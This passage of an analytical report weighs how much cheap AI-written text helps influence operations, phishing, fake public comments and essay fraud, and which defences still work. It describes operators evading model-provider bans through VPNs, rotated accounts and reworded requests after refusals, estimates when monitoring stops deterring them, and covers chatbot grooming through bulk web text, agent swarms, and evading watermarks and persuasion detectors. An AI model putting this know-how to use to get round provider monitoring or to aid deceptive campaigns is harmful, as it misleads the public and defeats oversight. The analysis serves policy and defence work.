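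The count includes posts that mocked or rebutted a story, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. But 8 per cent of a worldwide conversation is a large effect for a few stories about invented purchases, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such operations achieve nothing. The study doesn't show that better writing would help. Each story needed only one short text, which the influencers took to communities that, as Linvill puts it, want to believe it. Demand and distribution explain why this operation succeeded and why others failed.

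Cheap text could matter more when an operation aims to make an opinion look common. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different work from the DC Weekly study of the same title, is based on interviews in Taiwan and India. Fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan described deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how widespread certain narratives seem. That effort takes many different voices, and a language model can write the text for all of them.

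### Small effects in close contests

Another reply is that an operation doesn't need a large effect if an election is close. In an election with 5 million voters and a margin of 10,000, moving a little over 5,000 people from one side to the other would reverse the result. No survey of ordinary size could detect a shift of one voter in a thousand.

But the arithmetic also shows that such an operation would need many readers. If a message changes the vote of one in a hundred readers who do not already support the favoured candidate, it needs just over 500,000 such readers. If four-fifths of its readers are already supporters, as the 2016 data suggest they might be, it needs about 2.5 million readers in total. It also has to reach them shortly before the vote, because persuasion fades, and the other side must not answer it equally well. A text twice as persuasive would need half as many readers,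 but once a text is competent, better writing alone makes it more persuasive by far less than that.

A close race therefore makes small effects more valuable without making them easier to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that voters in such races have the least appetite for more propaganda. That claim depends on how much material voters already have, so it could be wrong for some groups, such as immigrants who follow politics in a language that neither party uses.

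### Swarms of agents

The reply with the largest implications is that AI may also take over the other work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software as a person would. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

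They expect such a swarm to overcome several limits at once. One operator could run thousands of personas and change what they all promote within minutes. The agents could map a social network, find communities likely to be receptive, and learn their slang. They could test many versions of a message on real users and spread whichever worked best. They could also stay in a community for months, which few operations can afford to pay people to do. If dozens of apparently unconnected members of a group then adopted the same opinion, others might follow, because people are often influenced by what those around them seem to think.

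Patience is probably the most important item on that list. Internet Research Agency employees had only a month to win their first 500 subscribers. An agent could spend a year making friends from a single account before mentioning politics. Operators could then use cheap labour to produce followers and trust, rather than having to buy or borrow them from a fixed supply.

One operator with patient agents might win a large following, but a hundred operators would compete for the same people's time. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if AI-written posts flood social media, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would make established channels even more valuable and make it harder for newcomers to compete.

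Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the Russian posts in 2016 as an example of how cost and slow pace limited human-run operations. They don't think technical shortcomings fully explain the lack of effect. But the data fit the sceptics' reading at least as well. The agency's posts spread through strongly Republican networks because people there wanted to share them, and a faster operation would not have changed what people elsewhere wanted to share.

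The paper calls its account of the harm a set of "conditional claims", and there is little direct evidence. AI CERTs describes a simulation by researchers at the University of Southern California in which a group of AI agents, given an instruction as simple as supporting a certain candidate, developed a coordinated strategy that nobody had scripted. This shows that agents can organise themselves, but a simulation cannot show how real people would respond or whether a platform would remove the accounts.

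Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, suggest it was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Internal documents are better evidence of what a company wants to do or sell than of what its product achieves. BBS, the Turkish firm behind the Malaysian election platform, also described its system in impressive terms, but its operation never got past Category Two.

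Some Americans want their government to use agents this way. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* proposes having agents collect and analyse material, write content for particular audiences and suggest when to release it. It argues that even the best content works less well if it reaches the wrong people at the wrong time.

### Text written for chatbots and search engines

An influence operation could get around the scarcity of human attention by publishing text for web crawlers, the software that collects pages for search engines and AI companies. Crawlers can read almost anything, and a chatbot could then deliver the message to people. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and believe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network already does it. They conclude that the network's main audience is machines because it copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and have few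 human visitors. If this works, the quantity of text matters directly, and the usual argument that human attention limits an operation doesn't apply.

The evidence about the network's purpose is indirect. LKM's sites also had many articles and few readers, and they were meant to climb search rankings. A contractor paid by the article would build something similar without considering chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a different operation with a clearer sign of intent. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

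The evidence that chatbots repeat propaganda is stronger than the evidence that anyone has trained them to do so. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a fake video that appeared on 20 October 2026 and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516. It gained more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when testers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it.

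Brandt's explanation is a data void, which occurs when people ask about something so new that no reliable source has written about it yet. She says it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. A day is too short for a company to retrain its model, so the chatbots must have found the claim on the web while answering.

How much cheap writing helps an operation depends on whether it works through grooming or data voids. If operators can change what a model learns in training, every extra article may help, and the effect could last until the company trains a new model. If chatbots give wrong answers mainly because of data voids, a few pages on a new subject are enough, thousands more add little, and the effect shrinks once journalists publish a rebuttal. The Talarico case fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, which would take longer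 to show and be harder to trace. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US officials were also worried about grooming before the November midterms, but presents this as a concern about what rivals might try.

| Method | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to write and translate posts | Observed in many operations |
| Using AI to pitch articles to real editors | Observed; nearly 100 published articles in the Iranian case |
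| Covert AI conversations with real people | Observed in a few cases, including the Reddit experiment |
| Chatbots repeating an operation's claims | Observed; not clear that the operators intended it |
| Publishing in bulk to influence AI systems | Apparently attempted; lasting effect on a model not shown |
| Agents working out a joint strategy from one goal | Shown in simulation |
| Agents handling most steps of a state campaign | Proposed by CSIS; GoLaxy's documents suggest interest |

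### What each side expects

If the sceptics are right, better models will produce more text in more languages, but a typical post will reach about as few people as it does now. Operators will spend what they save on things a model can't provide, such as influencers, local staff and access to broadcasters. The operations that reach the most people will be those that have an established channel or persuade someone who has one to carry their material.

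If Schroeder and colleagues are right, some operations will start with no followers and build a real audience with almost no staff. Their accounts will look unrelated, and people will notice a change in what their community seems to believe before anyone identifies the cause. If such an operation reached Category Three or Four without a radio station, paid influencers or friendly editors, it would be strong evidence against the sceptics.

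No public case from 2026 clearly meets that description, and the record so far supports the sceptics on reach. But in nearly all of these cases, operators used language models as writers, translators or office assistants while people ran the accounts. The cases are therefore a fair test of the effects of cheap writing, but they provide little evidence about agents. The closest thing to a trial of agents on real people is the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, in which a handful of largely automated accounts won some arguments in an unusually receptive forum.

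## Do phishing, fake public comments and essay fraud follow the same pattern?

An influence operation has to find an audience, and cheap text does little to help with that. But Brown and colleagues also applied their argument to phishing, abuse of government processes and fraudulent academic essays, which don't require an audience to be built. A phishing email only has to reach an inbox, government agencies invite anyone to comment on their plans, and universities mark whatever their students hand in. These are therefore the misuses where cheap text is most likely to make a large difference.

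### Phishing: the research took longer than the writing

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords, money or access to a computer system. Spear phishing targets a particular person or small group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. The participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and they thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails.

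Ordinary spam, toned down enough to get through spam filters, got 12 per cent of its recipients to click on a link. Emails written by human experts got 54 per cent to click, as did emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, the figure was 56 per cent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 54 and 56 per cent is less than one person.

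But the AI and the experts were doing different jobs. The AI looked up each recipient on the web and wrote an individual email, while the experts wrote a single email about research positions and sent it to their whole group. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) notes that there is little evidence comparing the two when both tailor their messages to the individual. Individual research seemed to add nothing in this test, since one well-targeted email did just as well, but it is easy to write one email that suits many people at a university. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' approach to do worse with a more varied group.

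To find out how much work the AI saved, the researchers did the job by hand for four people. Looking up each person took over 23 minutes on average, and writing the email took about ten. For this kind of phishing, at least, a model that could only write would therefore have saved less than a third of the time. Software that could also search the web saved more, and it found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of the participants. Searching and writing together cost about four cents per email.

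The researchers also estimated whether spear phishing is profitable. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one, a figure from ordinary online marketing that they used because they found no credible estimate for crime. An email that 54 per cent of people click on is then worth about $1.73. An expert who spends half an hour on it at average Russian wages costs $2.74, so the attack loses money. The AI version costs about 14 cents, including a minute of a person's time.

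This calculation counts half an hour of the expert's time for every recipient, although in the experiment one email served the whole group. Spread over 25 people, that half-hour costs about 11 cents each, and the expert is as profitable as the machine. The advantage of AI therefore depends on having many targets who are too different for one email. The attacker also has to recover the cost of the software, which Heiding and colleagues valued at $16,120 of a programmer's time. On the same assumptions, that would require emailing more than 10,000 people.

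All of this rests on the click rates of people who were expecting emails from strangers, so the rates in real inboxes could be much lower. Crime figures don't help much. Heiding and colleagues cite the FBI's count of phishing complaints, which rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But the FBI's annual reports show that the count peaked at about 324,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and fell to about 193,000 in 2024. The rise up to 2023 is therefore poor evidence that AI has made a difference, though it may still have made one, because people can't report an email they never recognised as phishing.

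### Why a bad email can be good business

The GPT-3 paper assumes that criminals want the most convincing text available. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives a reason to doubt this. Emails promising a share of a West African fortune are so notorious that most people laugh at them, yet the senders could easily name another country.

Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence that a person has to conduct. People who reply, take up hours of the scammer's time and then back out make the scam unprofitable. A ridiculous story puts them off at the start, so those who do reply are mostly very gullible. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* quotes Herley as saying that a more plausible email would bring more replies and more real victims, but less profit.

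The underlying condition is simple. Let d be the share of people who would pay if attacked, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of attacking someone who doesn't pay. Attacking everybody is profitable if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure for the attack to be profitable. If failures cost nothing, the attack is profitable as long as there are any victims. Herley mentions this case, with spam as an example, but assumes for the rest of the paper that attacks cost something. That assumption was reasonable in 2012 for scams that required conversation.

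A chatbot that can conduct the correspondence lowers the cost of each conversation. In an example with invented numbers, a scammer sends a million emails. A conversation costs $40 if a person spends ten hours on it at $4 an hour, and $1 if a chatbot handles it.

| | Crude email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| People who eventually pay | 50 | 100 |
| Income at $2,000 each | $100,000 | $200,000 |
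| Profit at $40 a conversation | $60,000 | −$600,000 |
| Profit at $1 a conversation | $99,000 | $180,000 |

The plausible email finds 50 more victims, worth $100,000, but requires 19,000 more conversations. It is therefore more profitable only if a conversation costs less than about $5.26. With human labour, improving the email would have lost this scammer money, which is the opposite of what the GPT-3 paper predicts. Once conversations are cheap, the scammer no longer has a reason to write badly. The example assumes that a chatbot gets money out of as many people as a human swindler does. That seems plausible given how well current models argue, but changing someone's answers to a survey about political attitudes is very different from getting them to make a bank transfer.

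Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails make money. Perhaps the crude ones come from beginners who can't produce anything better and mostly fail, while a few competent gangs earn more with other stories. If so, a language model helps the beginners simply by writing better emails for them. Herley's explanation and this one both predict that crude scams will become rarer as models spread, so a decline wouldn't show which is right.

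Under either explanation, the scammer still has to collect the money. Herley points out that thieves can steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage "mules" to move the money. Suppose the scammer in the example can collect from only 60 people. With the plausible email and a chatbot, he can stop after 12,000 conversations and make $108,000, just $9,000 more than the crude email would have earned him. Heiding and colleagues leave this stage out of their model and say that they have probably overestimated the profits as a result. Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), makes the general point that criminals who attack internet users at large need methods whose costs don't grow with the number of targets. AI has provided such a method for writing the emails and may be providing one for holding the conversations, but there is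 less sign of one for recruiting and managing mules.

### Public comments: the text was already free

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments on it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't favour particular websites. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that 96 per cent of them showed signs of search-and-replace, a simple technique that swaps synonyms in and out of a template. One college student submitted seven million. Producing comments in bulk didn't require a language model, but researchers could spot the fakes afterwards because they shared a structure.

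Weiss tested whether a language model would remove that weakness. In October 2019 he used the smallest version of GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His program submitted 1,001 comments over four days, which was 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 received, and he then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people to sort a selection of comments into human and machine-written. Although they had first practised on more obvious examples, they classified his comments correctly only 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

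Because Weiss withdrew the comments, his experiment can't show whether they would have changed the decision. Legally, the number of comments shouldn't matter much. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. The substance of each distinct argument is what counts, so a thousand rewordings of one objection count only once.

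The number of public comments does attract press coverage, but until recently people could inflate it without writing anything. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that the government's comment form asked anyone who attached a file how many people or entities it represented. The site accepted any figure up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. They tried this on one proposal, and its total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true count was around 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

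### Letters to politicians

Elected politicians have more reason than regulators to care how many people write to them. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, which was given the students' letters as examples. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues. Their Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports that legislators answered GPT-3's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. Reply rates were practically the same on guns and health. GPT-3's emails had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though not significantly, and a rate up to four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

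A reply shows that an office believed the email came from a constituent, but it doesn't show that the email changed anyone's vote. Some of the emails also contained errors that a quick check would have caught. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed.

Kreps and Kriner's more interesting argument is that a letter used to show a politician that somebody cared enough to write it, and a letter that takes no effort to write can't show that. Politicians who realise this will pay less attention to all letters and more to polls and public meetings. Fake letters would then work best for whoever sends them first, while people who write their own letters would keep losing influence even after the fake ones stopped working.

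### Whose name is on the comment

Recent campaigns suggest that names are harder to get than text. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting the Trump administration's proposed changes to 401(k) retirement accounts. Raw Story's summary of the findings, *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), says that the comments followed five templates and that some were in the names of people who had died. In five other cases, the people named or their families told reporters that they hadn't sent the comments. The article doesn't mention AI. A model could have worded all the comments differently for a few dollars, but some of the names would still have belonged to dead people.

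The best-documented campaign that may have worked was in Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air-quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, when most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff wrote to 172 people named on the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. Five answers are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 was false.

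AI's role is also unclear. Despite its headline, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it in this case. He says the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database, so about one in 25 would have sent a message. If that is true, CiviClick's main asset was the database. Klink said the messages made "a massive difference", but he has services to sell, and the board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

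AI's role is clearer in a campaign from August 2026, which Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) attributes to a fake consumer group. The group's website offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes entering a sentence that thanked the attorney general for trying to block the merger, which the site's AI turned into a request to stop opposing it. The site also asked her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job. A model can invent such a story in a second, but collecting it from a visitor would let the group attach a real person's name to it.

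Varied text makes work for the people who read it, even if it uses no real names and persuades no one. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that campaigns about energy projects and green regulations now often use AI to generate comments. *Tax Regulations* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, finds that AI-written comments make it harder for the Internal Revenue Service to identify duplicates, and that the service has no policy for handling them. One tax proposal in 2023 drew more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew. If that many comments came from five templates, staff could read five letters and count the rest, but if every comment were different and took two minutes to read, they would need almost 1,500 hours, which might suit an organisation that wanted to delay a rule.

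### Essay fraud: little else stands in the way

A student who wants to commit essay fraud needs only the essay, because the university already provides an account to submit it through and a marker who has to read it.

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) invented 33 students at the University of Reading. They submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 under those names in unsupervised online exams for five psychology modules. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, raised no concern about 94 per cent of the submissions. GPT-4's grades were on average half a grade boundary higher than the real students', though it lost this advantage in the final-year module. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which would make the comparison harder to interpret, and GPT-4 is now an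 old model.

Human ghostwriters weren't scarce before language models, at least for students who could pay. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?* (Newton, 2018) combined surveys of more than 54,000 students going back to 1978. On average, 3.5 per cent admitted to paying someone else to do their work, but in surveys from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7 per cent. Students chose whether to answer and reported their own cheating, so the true figures could well be higher.

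For students who cheat, a language model removes both the ghostwriter's fee and a witness. A ghostwriter knows that the client cheated and may keep the messages to prove it, much as PeaceData's freelancers could later describe their editors. In 2023, Kenyan writers who earned their living writing American students' coursework told the magazine Rest of World that they were losing orders to ChatGPT. Their lost orders are unusually direct evidence that models replaced paid human writers. Such evidence is hard to find for influence operations.

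Lost orders don't measure how much cheating has increased, because a student who used to pay a Kenyan writer and now uses a chatbot commits the same fraud for less money. Any increase has to come from students who would never have paid or trusted a stranger to write their essays, and there were many more of them. The remaining obstacle is the supervised exam, where students can't use a model unless they sneak in a device.

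### What separates these cases from propaganda

| Activity | How the text gets delivered | What is scarce once text is free | What one success brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation | Followers, influencers or an established outlet | Attention and trust | Usually very little |
| Phishing and scams | An email address | Ways to collect the money | Money or access |
| Fake public comments | An open form or a public inbox | Real names, and officials who still believe letters | Little, unless numbers sway the decision |
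| Essay fraud | The student's own account | Unsupervised assessment | A grade |

Cheaper text makes the most difference when delivery costs almost nothing, a single success is worthwhile, and nobody has to build an audience first. Essay fraud meets all three conditions, and so does phishing until the attacker has to collect the money. Fake public comments cost almost nothing to deliver and don't require building an audience, but a single comment achieves nothing by itself. An influence operation that starts without followers meets none of the three conditions.

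The difference is large even on cautious assumptions. By Heiding and colleagues' figures, 10,000 spear-phishing emails would cost about $1,400 and bring in about $17,000. If the click rate among real strangers were only a tenth of what they measured, the emails would still earn roughly $1,700, slightly more than they cost to send but not enough to pay for the software. For 10,000 posts, a typical account among those Two Six Technologies tracked on X would get between 200 and 3,300 likes, shares and replies, none of which it can sell.

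Some phishers aren't after money. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as a case whose value their model can't express in money. Russian military intelligence got into his email account, and WikiLeaks published thousands of his messages in the last month before the election. Newspapers and television channels reported on them, so the operation reached their audiences without having to build its own.

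## Which defences still work when the text looks human?

Language models remove many of the mistakes and copied phrases that used to expose foreign influence operations, although Musser thinks the models may still have trouble imitating how a small community talks.

Operators in Russia promoted a fake expert community called the International Burke Institute, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. The clues that OpenAI describes came from text ChatGPT hadn't written. An article on the institute's website mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties. A related Telegram channel, which posed as American, offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A current model would have corrected both phrases, so investigators can expect fewer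 such mistakes as operators use AI for more of their writing.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask for and ban those who misuse it. Musser extended his cost model to estimate how far this deters propagandists. In the extended model, λ is the chance that any one output leads to a ban, and P is what a ban costs the propagandist. He assumed that getting a new account takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average, and admitted that this might be generous.

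Bans therefore cost Pλ per output on average. Because only a share p of the outputs is usable, monitoring adds Pλ/p to the cost of each usable post:

cost of a checked post with monitoring = (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

In the earlier worked example, a writer earned $4 an hour and could either write 10 posts an hour or check 50 of a model's outputs. Suppose three-quarters of the outputs are usable and replacing an account takes 75 minutes of the writer's time, so P, the cost of replacing an account, is $5.

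| Chance of a ban per output (λ) | Average outputs per ban | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bans | 10.8 cents |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11.5 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 17.5 cents |
| 4.4% | 23 | 40 cents |
| 10% | 10 | 77.5 cents |

A person writes a post for 40 cents, so the model stops saving money when the detection rate, λ, reaches about 4.4 per cent. Musser's average break-even rate for a model of this reliability is 4 per cent, with a range from 0.9 to 12. In his simulations, detection rates below 0.1 per cent made little difference, rates between 0.1 and 1 per cent imposed a noticeable cost, and at 10 per cent the operator had no reason to use the model in nearly every case. More reliable models need stricter monitoring, because they save the operator more money and the operator will therefore tolerate more bans.

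A provider can also raise P. Musser gives the example of a $20 subscription that the operator has to buy again after each ban. In the worked example, that would raise P to $25 and lower the break-even rate from 4.4 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

Some bans set an operator back by far more than an hour or two. Anthropic found that LKM's 70 or so news sites, which looked independent, ran on shared hosting behind a single deployment. It published the deployment's identifier and a sample of the sites so that other companies could act against them. An operator who loses a network this way loses months of work, which Musser's formula doesn't include. The formula also leaves out the effect of mistaken bans. Campaign staff and advertisers also ask for batches of short, enthusiastic posts, and the Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned used the same template for politics and for shops. A provider that banned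 everyone who made such requests would lose many honest customers.

### When an unmonitored model is nearly as good

These thresholds assume that an operator who gives up on the monitored model has to go back to human writers. But the operator could also switch to an open-weight model, which no company monitors. The operator will then put up with monitoring only while it costs less than using the other model. If p₁ is the usable-output rate of the monitored model and p₂ that of the open-weight one, the condition is

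Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Suppose 75 per cent of the monitored model's outputs are usable, and 70 per cent of the open-weight model's. In the worked example, the operator switches to the open-weight model once λ passes 0.12 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when the only alternative was human writers. Switching adds less than a cent to the cost of a post. Monitoring can therefore cost this operator at most $77,000 over 10 million posts, down from about $2.9 million.

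Musser's averages lead to a similar conclusion. With no open-weight alternative, ideal monitoring costs a propagandist between just under $1 million and $3.5 million over 10 million posts, depending on how reliable the model is. If an open-weight model is 90 per cent as reliable as the monitored one, and more than half of each model's outputs are usable, the cost is under $250,000. Elsewhere he gives $740,000 for models whose outputs are usable 75 and 70 per cent of the time, but his own formula gives less than $100,000 with his average inputs.

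Small campaigns are an exception because setting up an open-weight model takes some money and effort. Musser supposes that an operator could spend $600 adapting one to be as reliable as a monitored model with a detection rate of 0.1 per cent. That would pay off only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 outputs. A lone operator who wants a few thousand posts would save money by using a monitored commercial service and accepting the occasional ban.

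Open-weight models now trail frontier models by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months since January 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. The gap is wider in some areas. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and four to six on public ones.

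Even a ten-month lag hardly matters for short posts. Models with 7 billion parameters could already write a persuasive message in 2024, so p₁ and p₂ are probably almost equal, and under the formula the operator then has no reason to accept any monitoring. If the monitored model refuses some requests, p₁ may even be lower than p₂. The lag matters more for work that open-weight models still do badly, such as running a large set of accounts without supervision. Monitoring can delay that kind of misuse until open-weight models catch up.

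### What bans and refusals have achieved

Many propagandists still go to some trouble to use ChatGPT and Claude, although by this reasoning they should have left long ago. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian state institutions got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. Musser suspected that propagandists might choose the easiest tool to use over the cheapest, and the cases of the past two years support him.

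Model providers see an operator's instructions as well as the finished text, so they have evidence that readers lack, however well the text is written. The Iranian operators hid their location from Anthropic's systems but then named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. The operator whom Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates had given Claude a standing document that named the senior officials who were to receive the work.

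The bans seem to have been more a nuisance than a deterrent. The operator in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 3,300 headlines, stories and image descriptions, or about 114 per account. Even if every account had ended in a ban, λ would have been at most 0.9 per cent, well below the 4 per cent that Musser thought necessary. The true rate was probably lower, because the operator also rotated accounts to get around usage limits. Anthropic expects the people behind this operation to return and has built detection for their habits.

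Others have already come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. Cooperation between companies helps against operators who spread their work over several services. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. A tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner led to the Central African case. So at least two of Anthropic's nine cases began with information from outside the company.

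Refusals have changed what operators got from a model but seldom changed their aims. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, which may have mattered a great deal to the people who would have been named. When Claude objected to the political criteria for grading the radio station's staff, the same operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. The firm behind the Malaysian election platform also negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building. The Chinese team had apparently gone ahead with its attack on Sanae Takaichi in a similar way.

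Refusals work best when a request is obviously harmful, such as a demand to accuse a named person of terrorism. Most requests for propaganda are not. A request for 50 cheerful posts about electricity prices looks harmless unless one knows that they will be posted under the names of 50 invented citizens.

### Detectors and watermarks

Detectors of machine-written text often have trouble with unfamiliar material. *Propaganda Forensics* reviews the main methods. Classifiers trained on examples do well on similar text but much worse on text from other models, on other subjects or in other languages. Other methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to use likelier words than human writing, but the results depend on which model is used. Methods that make small changes to a text and measure how its probability shifts become less reliable once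 somebody has edited the text.

The best recent detectors, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, are far more accurate, but they also flag honest people who write with AI. Antoniuk reports that local employees wrote articles for the Russian front organisation in Latin America, and even a perfect detector would have cleared those articles.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the model adds as it writes. In a common design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the software uses a secret rule before each word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text contains about 50 per cent green words, while watermarked text might contain 70 per cent.

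The method is less reliable on short texts. In a post of 40 tokens, 70 per cent green means 28 green tokens. About 0.8 per cent of human posts of that length would reach 28 by chance, so a platform that checked a million human posts would wrongly flag some 8,000. In an article of 400 tokens, 70 per cent means 280 green tokens, which would practically never happen by chance. A watermark could therefore expose a fake news site much more reliably than a fake commenter.

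Watermark detection works only if the operator's model adds a watermark. *Propaganda Forensics* judges watermarks unsuitable against adversaries because the defender needs access to the model that wrote the text. Musser notes that most proposals at the time added the watermark on top of a finished model, so a user who had downloaded the model could remove it. He saw more promise in research on watermarks that survive retraining, but nobody knew whether they were feasible. Even a durable watermark wouldn't help with open-weight models already in circulation without one.

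Another approach is to detect persuasion itself, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion is harder to detect when AI writes it. They took persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on r/ChangeMyView, and used four language models to generate new versions. The collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages. They then used the same four models to classify texts as persuasive or not, and scored the results with F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags neutral ones.

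| What the researchers asked for, in English | Change in detection score compared with human text |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.7% lower |
| A version with subtler persuasion | 20.4% lower |
| A version with stronger persuasion | 5.3% higher |
| A new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary | 9.8% higher |

Without instructions to be subtle, the models wrote heavy-handed text that was easier to detect than human writing. When they were asked to be subtle, their text was much harder to detect. This pattern held in all six languages. An operator who wants to evade this kind of filter therefore has an advantage, at least against detectors not specially trained for the task.

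It is less clear how much that advantage is worth. Modzelewski and colleagues counted the subtle versions as persuasive after two people had checked a sample of the collection, but they didn't measure whether any of the texts changed a reader's mind. Some of the subtle versions may have been hard to detect because they had less persuasion left in them. Even a perfect persuasion detector would not identify an influence operation, since newspaper columns, charity appeals and election leaflets are also meant to persuade.

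### Reading a whole site instead of one article

Investigators have a better chance when they examine everything an operation has published. *Propaganda Forensics* took this approach, comparing 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to CopyCop, the Russian network, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the publisher of the newspaper *Ouest-France*.

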